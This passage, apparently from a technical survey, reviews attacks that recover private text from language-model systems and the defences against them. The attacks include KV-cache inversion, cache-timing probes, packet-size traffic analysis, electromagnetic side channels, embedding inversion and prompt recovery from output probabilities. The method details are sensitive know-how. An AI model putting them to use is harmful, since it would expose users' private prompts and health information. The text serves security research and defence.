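Luo and colleagues tested the likeliest tokens first, in batches of 256. They accepted a token if its distance from the stolen vector was more than three standard deviations below the batch average. About 0.13% of wrong tokens pass this test by chance. If the right token is the 64th tested, the attacker has a 92% chance of reaching it without accepting a wrong one. The chance of getting 20 such tokens in a row right is 18%, and a single error disturbs the comparisons that follow.

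An attacker can avoid most of these errors by first running known texts through the model to measure how far correct and incorrect tokens usually are from the target. The table gives the semantic similarity between the original and reconstructed prompts. Unrelated text scores below about 0.1. Cells with three numbers give the scores for the first, middle and last layers.

| Cache from | Attacker's weights | Inversion, first layer | Matching, fixed threshold | Matching, calibrated threshold |
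|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Same model | 1.00 | 0.45, 0.77, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 0.07 | 0.87, 0.65, 0.76 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after further training | Original Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.64, 0.49, 0.64 | 0.89, 0.26, 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-7B | 0.07 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 |

The attacker needs weights closely related to the target model's. The attack failed completely between Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained separately, even though their designs are nearly the same. A company that adapts a public model and keeps the new weights secret therefore gets only partial protection.

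Matching is also fast, taking about 5 seconds per prompt on Llama-3.2-1B. Luo and colleagues cut this to 2.2 seconds by testing only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary, which kept 96% of the accuracy.

A third attack loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction to repeat the earlier text. It needs the cache from every layer and recovers the text less exactly, with an average similarity of 0.58. Luo and colleagues argue that it would still work on systems that discard part of the cache to save memory, where exact matching fails.

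### Scrambling the cache

KV-Cloak, the defence that Luo and colleagues propose, scrambles the cache with secret matrices instead of encrypting it. It treats the keys of a block of 16 tokens as a matrix K with one row per token, and stores

K′ = SP(K + A)M.

S mixes the rows and M mixes the columns. Both are secret but stay the same across prompts. If the server used only these two, an attacker could submit chosen prompts, watch how K′ changed and solve for S and M.

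P prevents this by shuffling the rows into a new random order for every block, so the attacker no longer knows which row belongs to which token. Shuffling does not affect the model's answer, because attention computes a weighted sum, which is the same in any order, and the keys already encode each token's position.

A is a secret mask with unusually large numbers in known places. After undoing S and M, the server can use these numbers to work out how it shuffled the rows. It can then subtract the mask without having stored the order.

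The server can build M into the model's weights in advance, which leaves little work for each request. KV-Cloak then took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte, or 0.45% of the time needed to compute the cache. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with or without KV-Cloak. With KV-Cloak on, the text recovered by all three attacks was no closer to the original than random text.

Luo and colleagues designed these attacks for unprotected caches, and the defence may offer little margin against a more determined attacker. They estimate that finding the secret matrices takes about (b²d + bd²) × b! operations, where b is the number of tokens in a block and d is the length of each key. With b = 16 and d = 128, that is about 6 × 10^18 operations. A modern graphics processor can do roughly 10^14 operations per second, so it would need less than a day if the estimate is close to correct.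 Using blocks of 32 tokens would multiply the number of operations by more than 10^22.

Adding random noise worked much worse. At ε = 10^8, which is far too large to guarantee any privacy, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score dropped to 28.3%. At the same setting, calibrated matching still recovered prompts on Llama-3.2-1B with a similarity of at least 0.97.

KV-Cloak must also keep its secret matrices where the operator can't read them, such as in protected hardware. For Llama-3.1-8B, the matrices take up less than a megabyte, so they fit there easily, though the cache itself would not. The current version does not support caches that store numbers as low-precision integers.

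### Timing a shared cache

Customers who cannot read a shared cache can still test what it contains, because a reply starts sooner when the server has already processed the prompt's opening. Addagada (2026) timed this in *Governing the KV Cache*, using Qwen2.5-7B and a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the opening and 32.8 milliseconds when it was already cached.

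An attacker who knows how a victim's prompt begins can send that beginning followed by a guess at the next words. A faster reply suggests the guess is right, and the attacker can then guess the words that follow. The attacker's guess also enters the cache, so repeating it would bring a fast reply even if the victim never typed it. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared opening, model size, server load and hardware.

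Luo and colleagues argue that modern memory management makes such attacks impractical. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses only complete blocks. The attacker therefore has to guess 16 tokens at once, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^80 combinations. Even if a language model narrowed each token to ten options, 10^16 combinations would remain, and testing them all at 1,000 guesses per second would take more than 300,000 years.

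This argument is convincing for free text, but many business applications put a few details into a fixed template. Addagada gives the example of a request to show an account's transactions for a given month. Someone who uses the same application can learn the template, so only the details are unknown. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, but perhaps as few as 10,000 if the attacker knows which branch issued it.

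Checking a particular account number takes one request, however large the blocks are. With a list of account numbers, an attacker could find out which customers the service had recently dealt with. But a fast reply shows only that someone sent a matching prompt. If the patient from earlier used a pharmacy's standard form to ask about ibuprofen and lithium, another customer could learn that someone had asked about that combination. This would identify the patient only if the form included a name or number, or if the attacker already knew who was using the service.

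The block argument also does not apply to SGLang, another popular serving program, because it can match prompt openings of any length. Addagada cites an earlier attack, InputSnatch, that worked on structured prompts under realistic limits on the number of requests. It recovered the name of a disease in 62% of cases but a description of symptoms in only 13.5%. This fits the view that short fields are at much greater risk than free text.

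### Separating customers without losing the speed

Giving each customer a separate cache removes the signal between customers. A server finds each cached block by its hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. If the server includes a secret value for each customer when it hashes the first block, all the later hashes change too, so one customer's request won't match another's entry. vLLM offers this option.

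With separate caches, the server has to process popular prompt openings again for every customer, which slows responses. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that separate caches raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-weight model under moderate load. On smaller models, the wait grew several-fold as load increased.

Addagada proposes adding the secret value only where the private part of the prompt begins, which requires the operator to know where that is. If 2,000 of a prompt's 2,119 tokens are a standard introduction, this should keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing. That figure is an estimate from the timings above, and Addagada tested the main defence only in simulation.

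Yan and Zhang instead keep one shared cache and hide the difference in speed. Their system, Mirage, counts how many different continuations people have tried after the same sensitive opening. When the count passes a limit, Mirage delays replies so that they look as if the server had found nothing in the cache. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst. During the delay, the graphics processor can work on other requests.

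In tests on SGLang, Mirage reduced the success rate of three published attacks to roughly that of random guessing. But it leaves the first few guesses undisguised, since it needs them to recognize an attack. An attacker who only wants to check one account number could do so before the delay begins.

Another approach is to share the cache for only the harmless parts of a prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CACHEPRUNE*, point out that users had written only 8.8% of the text in one collection of search-based prompts, and the rest was instructions and retrieved documents. Their system, CachePrune, uses a detector to mark sensitive tokens and lets customers share the cache for long stretches of the remaining text, even when those stretches appear at different positions.

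An attacker with unlimited guesses recovered none of the marked tokens through the cache, because CachePrune never shares them. The attacker guessed 2.2% of them exactly from the surrounding text, and guessed a synonym for 6.4%. With CachePrune, the first token of a reply arrived up to 4.5 times sooner than with no sharing. The test was favourable because the researchers filled the cache with near-copies of the test prompts that differed only in the sensitive words.

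Tokens that the detector misses can still leak. The detector in these tests, Presidio, looks for personal identifiers such as names and phone numbers, so it might well leave "lithium" unmarked, although that is the most revealing word in the patient's question. CachePrune's stricter setting, which treats everything the user wrote as sensitive, would avoid this problem.

Leaving private words out of the shared part of a cache may not protect them, because the keys and values of later tokens can contain information about them. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, tested this with 100 common surnames. They put a sentence giving a name before a document, ran both through a model and saved only the document's cache. They used this cache in a new conversation that did not mention the name. The model produced the right name at least once in three attempts for 35 of the 100 names.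 When they built the cache without the opening sentence, the model produced none of the names.

The test made a leak more likely than in normal use. The saved part ended with a request to state the name, which probably led the model to carry the name forward, and the new conversation asked for it again. The test still shows that private information can move from one conversation to another without any timing measurements. Ikeda and colleagues avoid the problem by processing each shared document on its own, before any user's text is involved.

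CachePrune does not do this. It takes shared stretches from real users' requests, including text that came after sensitive words. It chooses stretches that depend mainly on their own content. When it reuses one, it recomputes the quarter of the tokens that depend most on what came before. This probably reduces the leak, but Wu and colleagues tested only what an attacker could learn by detecting reuse.

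Some services also reuse a finished answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that this also creates measurable differences in speed. Adding a secret value to the hash would not help, because the service compares meanings instead of looking for an exact match. Addagada concludes that each customer needs a separate store of answers.

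### The size and timing of encrypted replies

Someone who watches a user's internet connection cannot read the encrypted messages but can see how large they are and when they arrive. The usual encryption for web traffic adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so if a service sends its reply one token at a time, the packet for "lithium" is four bytes larger than the packet for "can". The sequence of packet sizes and delays therefore depends on the reply's wording.

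In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals a conversation's topic to an observer such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

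They scored each classifier by its precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about the target topic), averaged over every level of recall (the share of conversations about that topic that it flagged). For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes usually revealed much more than timing. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone.

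A real observer would have to find rare conversations among many harmless ones. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that a classifier could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms.

That estimate is uncertain because the projected figures imply that each test used only about 2,300 harmless conversations. With so few, one false alarm could lower a projected precision from 100% to about 10%. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,300 harmless conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 800. At that rate, an observer who found a fifth of the target conversations would get about 60 false alarms for each correct detection. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the estimate conservatively.

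The harmless questions were also about random subjects, so the test was probably easier than telling money laundering apart from tax evasion. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and a real observer could watch the same person over many conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or began informing providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or did not respond. All the scores above predate the fixes.

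OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. The table compares this padding with two alternatives on GPT-4o-mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | Service | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
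| Sending five tokens at a time | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Sending fake packets between real ones | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Random text hides the length of each token but not the timing. Sending tokens in larger batches hides some of both. In simulations, batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models. On live services, however, classifiers still scored 99% on Alibaba's models, which already sent about four tokens at a time, and 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent almost 18.

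McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, even though the scores fell by only a few points. This is plausible for rare topics, where a few extra false alarms can make the results useless. Padding every packet to the same size and sending packets at a constant rate would protect users better, but it would slow replies and greatly increase traffic.

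### Signals from the processor

A user can avoid the provider and the network by running a small model at home or on a phone. But an attacker who can already run software on that device may be able to observe the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When the model looks up a token's row in the embedding table, that row enters the cache. The attacker's program can remove a row from the cache, wait, and time how long the row takes to load. A quick load means the model has just used that token. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack of this kind that recovered up to 40% of English text.

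Alhalawani and colleagues used an attack that needs no software on the device. They ran Llama-3.2-1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and held a magnetic probe against the underside of the circuit board, directly beneath the processor. They took recordings while the model computed its logits from the final hidden state. The electrical activity during this step varies with the numbers in the hidden state.

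They made 120,750 recordings of the model producing 50 words connected with health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They turned each recording into an image showing the strength of each frequency over time, and trained an image classifier on most of the images. It identified the word in 97.2% of the remaining recordings. Classifiers trained on the raw signal were right 5–7% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. With 250 training recordings per word instead of about 1,700, the image classifier's accuracy was 89%.

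This classifier can only identify the 50 words it was trained on. To go beyond them, Alhalawani and colleagues trained another network to estimate the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state. They multiplied the estimate by the model's public output matrix, which gave a score for each of the 128,256 tokens. For the 50 original words, the correct token had the highest score in 94.3% of recordings.

For 25 words that were not in the training data, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of recordings, with a median rank of 54, but it almost never reached the top five. The attack can therefore narrow down an unfamiliar word but cannot identify it. Earlier versions of the network often ranked related words highly, such as "doctor" for "clinic", so an attacker might still learn the subject.

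Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to recover the user's prompt from the estimated hidden state. They trained a language model on about 2.6 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, generated using the public weights without physical measurements. The reconstructed prompts had an average semantic similarity of 0.82 to the originals, and 88.7% contained the right keyword. Some errors were close to the original word, such as "influen" for "influenza".

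These prompts were unusually easy to reconstruct. Each asked the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword and nothing else, so the keyword was also a word the model was about to produce. Recovering it shows little about whether the hidden state would reveal a diagnosis that appears only in the question. The fixed wording may also have raised the similarity score, because any reconstruction asking for "hello" and some other word would already be close to the original.

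The laboratory conditions also made the attack easier. The researchers fixed the processor's speed, whereas a normal device changes it constantly. They also modified the software to send an electrical signal marking the step they wanted to record. They suggest that an attacker could instead find this step by searching for repeating patterns in the recorded signal, but they did not demonstrate this. Their training and test recordings came from the same collection, so accuracy might be lower on another day or another board. Phones and computers that run models on graphics processors may also be harder to attack, because they do many calculations at once and at higher speeds.

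Metal shielding would weaken the signal, and doing the multiplications in a random order would make recordings harder to compare. Alhalawani and colleagues proposed both defenses but did not measure how well they work or how much they slow the model.

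## Recovering text from stored embeddings

A search system that matches by meaning computes an embedding vector for every passage in advance. For each question, it returns the passages whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. Storing one vector per passage keeps the search fast and the database small. A million vectors of 768 numbers each take up about 3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. If the passages averaged 100 tokens, storing a hidden state for every token would take about 100 times as much space.

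Many organisations store their embeddings in a database hosted by another company. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) studies an arrangement in which the owner of the documents keeps the text and sends only embeddings to a host such as Pinecone or Weaviate, which returns the number of the matching document. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) points out that some organisations may store embeddings without the text to comply with policies on keeping as little data as possible. Neither practice protects privacy if someone who holds an embedding can recover the text from it.

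### Why a single vector is harder to invert

An embedding model computes a hidden state for every token and then usually averages them into one embedding. An attacker who has every hidden state can confirm the first token before guessing the second. The average combines all the tokens, so an attacker who has only the embedding must guess a whole passage, embed it and measure how close the result is to the stored embedding. Changing one word in a long passage may barely change the average. Developers also train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, so a paraphrase can score almost as well as the original.

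The vector still has more than enough capacity to hold the text. At 16-bit precision, 768 numbers hold about 12,300 bits, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 need only about 480. Yet the two earlier attacks that Morris and colleagues tested on 32-token passages recovered only about half of the words and did not recover any passage exactly.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris and colleagues' Vec2Text attack doesn't require access to the embedding model's weights, but the attacker must be able to submit texts to the model. One of the two networks the attacker trains, the inverter, takes an embedding and guesses the passage. It learns from millions of passages that the attacker has embedded. Embedding five million passages of 70 tokens each cost about $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

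The second network, the corrector, learns to turn the inverter's guesses into the true passages. In each round it computes

x_{t+1} = C(e, φ(x_t), e − φ(x_t), x_t),

where e is the stolen embedding, x_t is the current guess and φ is the embedding model. The corrector's inputs are therefore the target, the guess's own embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. During the attack, the attacker queries φ once for each new guess.

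One test sentence gave the birth date and birthplace of Nabo Gass, a German painter. The first guess had the wrong day, year and town, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target embedding. The second guess had the right year and the third lacked only a comma; both scored 0.99. The fourth was exact and scored 1.00. Morris and colleagues found no sign that different passages share an embedding, so an attacker can use a perfect score to confirm the text.

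Most of the attack's accuracy comes from correcting its first guess. On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open-weight model, the inverter's first guesses were never exactly right, but after 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% were. This rose to 92.0% when the attack tried several corrections in each round and kept those whose embeddings were closest to the target embedding. In a separate comparison, a corrector that received the guess's embedding as an input recovered 52.0% of passages exactly, while one without it recovered 4.2%.

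In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated these tests with the networks Morris and colleagues had released. The table shows the share of passages each team recovered exactly. Ada-002 is an older OpenAI embedding model.

| Embedding model | Longest passage in training | Passages tested | Morris and colleagues | Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
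| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Ada-002 | 32 tokens | 32 tokens | 60.9% | – |
| Ada-002 | 128 tokens | 32 tokens | – | 4.8% |
| Ada-002 | 128 tokens | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Exact recovery falls steeply as passages get longer, but at 81 tokens the reconstructions still had an F1 of 84 out of 100. An attacker also has to train on passages of about the same length as the targets, so shorter passages are not always easier to recover, as the third row shows. Morris and colleagues tested passages of up to 128 tokens, while many real databases store passages of several hundred.

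Unfamiliar subjects also reduce accuracy. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, F1 was 51.5 in the original study and 36.4 in the replication. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used different versions of the networks and smaller samples.

Names are easy to recover. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on 32-token extracts from hospital notes, with the patients' names replaced by fake ones. It recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of extracts exactly. It did worse on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic" than on general ones such as "transferred". Someone who stole these vectors could therefore often learn who a patient was, even if the recovered text got some clinical details wrong.

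Seputis and colleagues also embedded leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. The attack on ada-002 embeddings exactly recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium and 4% of the hard. The attack on GTR-base embeddings recovered none, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

Elaasar and Lopes trained new inverters and correctors for two newer commercial models. They tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, slightly longer than the patient's question about ibuprofen and lithium. The attack ran for at most five rounds, with one guess per round. The table shows exact matches, ignoring capitalization.

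| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions and instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

They did not measure what the networks would write without the embedding. This omission matters little for exact matches, since a network would very rarely produce the right 70-character sentence by chance. But common openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health texts easier to recover. Those texts were also not patient records. More rounds and more guesses per round would probably raise all the scores, as they did for Morris and colleagues.

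### Attacks that need less

To use Vec2Text, an attacker has to know which embedding model produced the vectors, query that model freely and train networks specific to it. Elaasar and Lopes took 28 to 48 hours on five graphics processors to train one such network, a corrector. Later attacks relax these requirements.

An attacker who does not know a system's embedding model may be able to identify it from search results. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) assumes that the system searches public documents and uses one of a known list of models. The attacker sends the system a question, runs the same search with each candidate model, and scores each candidate by dividing the number of documents both searches return by the number that at least one returns. If the system returns documents A, B and C and a candidate returns A, B and D, the score is 2/4, which rules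 that candidate out.

Nonsense strings and instructions often distinguish the models better than ordinary questions do. Some of these queries still worked when a second model reordered the results. The method reveals only the model's name, so the attacker still has to obtain the vectors some other way.

Raelijohn and colleagues also report that ZSinvert, an inversion attack Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, does not need a model trained to turn embeddings back into text. An ordinary language model proposes continuations and paraphrases, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. It works on any embedding model the attacker can query.

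*ALGEN* (2025) describes an attack that needs few example texts embedded by the victim model. The attacker trains an inverter for their own embedding model, then embeds a small set of texts with both models. If the rows of V are the victim model's vectors and the rows of A are the attacker's vectors for the same texts, the attacker finds the matrix W that brings VW as close as possible to A. Multiplying a stolen vector by W produces a vector that the attacker's inverter can convert to text. A single example was enough for partial success, and results stopped improving at about 1,000 examples.

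*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for advance training. A language model writes candidate sentences, and the attack uses the victim model's embeddings of them to keep updating a linear map between the attacker's and victim's embedding spaces. The attacker can then use their own model to choose which candidates to pursue.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a network that recovers text from a stolen embedding without querying the victim's embedding model during the attack. Repeated queries cost money and might attract attention. The network starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, guided only by the stolen embedding.

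TEIA (Huang et al., 2024) works without queries but needs a small leaked set of texts with their embeddings. On OpenAI embeddings of one set of sentences, it recovered little of the wording, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.22.

### Translating vectors from an unknown model

Someone who steals a database may have only the vectors, without knowing which model produced them or being able to query it. Gao (2023), in *Vec2Vec*, trained a network to convert one model's embeddings into another's, using texts embedded by both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that a separate method, named vec2vec, can translate embeddings without such pairs.

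The vec2vec method relies on different models arranging texts in similar ways. In any good embedding model, passages about ibuprofen are probably close to passages about aspirin and far from passages about gardening. Vec2vec uses this shared structure to match two sets of vectors, similar to how someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same country, drawn at different angles, by their shapes alone.

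It trains a translator F from the unknown space to a known one, and another translator back. A third network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, which pushes the translators to produce realistic output. To preserve meaning, translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original, and the dot product of any two translated vectors, F(u_i) · F(u_j), must stay close to the original u_i · u_j.

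Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated new vectors and checked whether each was closer to the correct text's vector than to the vectors of 8,191 other texts. Between models from different design families, 82% to 100% of translations passed this test. From GTE to GTR-base, 91% passed with all the training rules, and 0% passed without the rule on relations between vectors. When the translator was trained on 50,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, 81% passed, but with 10,000 the rate fell to 1%. A small database may therefore be hard to translate. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the neural translators with linear transformations.

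On hospital records, the same measure fell to between 1% and 60% for models from different families. Jha and colleagues also ranked 2,673 disease descriptions by closeness to each translated record. The ten closest included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. When the same model embedded both the records and the descriptions, the figure was at least 76%.

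The researchers ran ZSinvert on the translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, then asked GPT-4o whether the output revealed anything about the original emails. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that it did for 80% of them. One email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. This reveals the email's topic but falls well short of Vec2Text's word-for-word recovery of short passages.

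These tests were also easier than a real theft would be. The translators were trained on the unknown model's embeddings of Wikipedia passages before being tested on hospital records and emails. A thief with only a hospital's vectors would have to train a translator on those, and would probably have to compare them with embeddings of quite different text.

### Protecting stored vectors

A defence has to make the text hard to reconstruct while keeping the embeddings useful for search. Morris and colleagues tried adding random noise, replacing each embedding e with e + λg, where g is a vector of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and λ sets the amount of noise. Seputis and colleagues tried quantization, rounding each number in the embedding to 8 bits.

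The table measures retrieval accuracy in nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. It measures reconstruction quality in BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100 and counts matching sequences of up to four words. Both tests used GTR-base, but on different collections, so the two sets of rows are not directly comparable. The quantization figures are averages over five collections.

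| Protection | Retrieval accuracy | Reconstruction quality | Tested against an attacker who adapts to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.302 | 80.4 | – |
| Noise, λ = 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | No |
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | No |
| Noise, λ = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | No |
| No quantization | 0.368 | 50.6 | – |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.366 | 21.4 | No |

Adding noise at λ = 0.01 seems an excellent tradeoff, since it lowers reconstruction quality by nearly 90% and retrieval accuracy by only 2%. But the margin for error is small. At λ = 0.1, the noise added to a 768-dimensional embedding of length 1 is almost three times as long as the embedding itself, and search stops working.

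The corrector in this test was trained only on clean embeddings, and the noisy embeddings retain more information than its failure suggests. Suppose the embedding of a wrong guess has a similarity of 0.99 with that of the right passage, so the two vectors are 0.14 apart. The wrong guess will be closer to the noisy vector only if the noise shifts the right passage's vector more than 0.07 towards it. At λ = 0.01, that is seven standard deviations, so it would almost never happen. An attacker who embeds guesses without noise could still recognise the right passage, though finding it might take longer. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training the corrector on noisy embeddings might restore some of its accuracy.

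Quantization probably offers even less lasting protection. If the largest number in a vector is about 0.1, rounding moves each number by at most 0.0004. That is smaller than the typical noise at λ = 0.001, which hardly hindered Vec2Text. The drop in BLEU may therefore be due more to the trained networks being brittle than to lost information. The rounded vector still has 6,144 bits, far more than a 32-token passage needs. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could train an inverter on quantized vectors.

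*ALGEN* reports that none of the existing defences it tested could stop its attack while keeping the embeddings useful. This is a further reason to doubt protections tested only against an unmodified Vec2Text.

The owner could also multiply every vector by a secret rotation matrix Q before uploading it, and do the same with each search query. Rotation preserves angles and lengths, so (Qa) · (Qb) = a · b and retrieval accuracy does not change. An attacker who ran Vec2Text without knowing Q would be comparing its guesses with a target in the wrong space. But a rotation is a linear map, and ALGEN estimates linear maps from examples. Anyone who can add documents and see the stored vectors can collect such examples, and 768 independent ones determine a 768-dimensional rotation. Even without examples, a rotated database is another unknown embedding space of the kind that vec2vec translates. Neither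 Morris and colleagues nor Seputis and colleagues tested this defence.

Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access controls and retention limits as the text they came from. An organisation that deletes a patient's record should also delete its embedding, including copies in caches and backups. These measures do not affect retrieval accuracy, but they do not protect vectors that an attacker has already copied. They also cannot keep vectors from a hosting company that must read them to run the search, so an owner who does not trust the host with the text should not trust it with ordinary embeddings either.

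## Recovering prompts from output probabilities and generated text

Most customers of a language model see the text it writes and, on some services, the probabilities of each next token, but not its hidden states or anyone's embeddings. The text and probabilities depend on everything in the model's input, which often includes text the customer has never seen. Many applications put a system prompt (instructions from the developer) before every question, and some also add a user's profile or private documents.

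### Why probabilities carry so much of the prompt

A model might begin its answer to the patient's question about ibuprofen and lithium with "Ibuprofen", a word that would fit thousands of questions. But the question also changes the probabilities of the roughly 128,000 tokens the model did not choose. It might make "kidney" a thousand times more likely than a question about gardening would. Many such changes together narrow down what the question was.

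In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues tested how long an early word continues to affect a model's output probabilities. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared Llama-2-7B's probabilities with and without the change. Further into the passage, the probabilities of the most likely tokens became almost identical, but many bits in the full list of probabilities still differed, even about 100 tokens after the change. This shows that an early word leaves a trace, but not that anyone can decode it, since a tiny numerical disturbance can also flip many bits.

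The full list has far fewer independent numbers than its length suggests. The model computes its logits as

z = Wh,

where h is the final hidden state, with d numbers, and W is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B, every one of the 128,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, so z can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. Suppose a toy model has h = (a, b) and four tokens, whose rows in W are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are 0, a, b and a + b, and anyone who knows the first three can work out the fourth.

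Services return probabilities instead of logits, but this hides very little. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's removes the constant:

log p_i − log p_k = (w_i − w_k) · h,

where w_i is row i of W. For Llama-3-8B, 4,097 probabilities give 4,096 equations, which is normally enough for someone with W to solve for h. Someone without W can still get h multiplied by an unknown fixed matrix, and can train an inverter on that. A full set of precise probabilities therefore reveals about as much as the last token's hidden state, which is much harder to invert than the states at every position.

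### Learning to invert probabilities

Morris, Zhao and colleagues published the first method for recovering prompts from output probabilities in 2024. They took the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities that Llama-2-7B assigned to possible first tokens of its reply, split the list into 42 pieces, and used small networks to turn each piece into a vector with the same form as a token embedding. The language model T5 then estimated the prompt from these vectors. The researchers trained T5 on 2.33 million prompts, most of them short instructions.

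The inverter exactly recovered 23.4% of new prompts of the same kind from the chat version of Llama-2-7B, with an average F1 of 75.8 out of 100. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2, scores hardly changed between versions with 117 million and 1.5 billion weights, so the larger model's extra layers did not make prompts harder to recover.

The inverter often recovered the general form of a prompt but got the details wrong. It reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. When Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts, the inverter recovered the right country 84% of the time, but first names only 6% of the time and surnames 2%. Vec2Text recovered names much better, perhaps because it corrects its guesses over several rounds, but a similar correction step did not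 improve the inverter's results.

Few services return all the probabilities, but a customer may be able to rebuild the missing ones. Some services offer a setting called logit bias, which adds a bonus to the logit of a chosen token. The smallest bonus that makes a token the model's top choice equals the gap between its logit and the highest one. If a = 3 and b = 1 in the toy model, the logits are 0, 3, 1 and 4, and the second token needs a bonus of just over 1 to overtake the fourth. A customer can find each gap by trying different bonuses, halving the range of possible values each time. Together, the gaps determine all the probabilities.

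In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the equation z = Wh to reduce the number of probabilities an attacker must collect. About d probabilities contain the same information as the full list, so they estimate that an attacker would need about 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of 100,277. The shorter lists also let them train an inverter on probabilities from many steps of a reply instead of one.

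With one generation step, the inverter recovered 24.3% of prompts to Llama-2-7B Chat exactly, so the compression lost little or nothing. With 64 steps, it recovered 51.1%. Chat models tend to paraphrase a prompt as they answer it, so later steps reveal words that the first does not. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" only after the model had written "fear". Some of the improvement must therefore come from the words of the reply, which the inverter can infer from the highest probability at each step.

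Probabilities can leak a prompt even when the visible answer is a single word. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, studied systems that put a user's age, gender and past ratings into a prompt and ask a language model what to recommend. The answer may be just "Yes" or "No", but the system also receives the logits for further processing. They used intercepted logits to recover nearly 65% of the films or books in the prompts at best, and the correct age and gender in 87% of cases.

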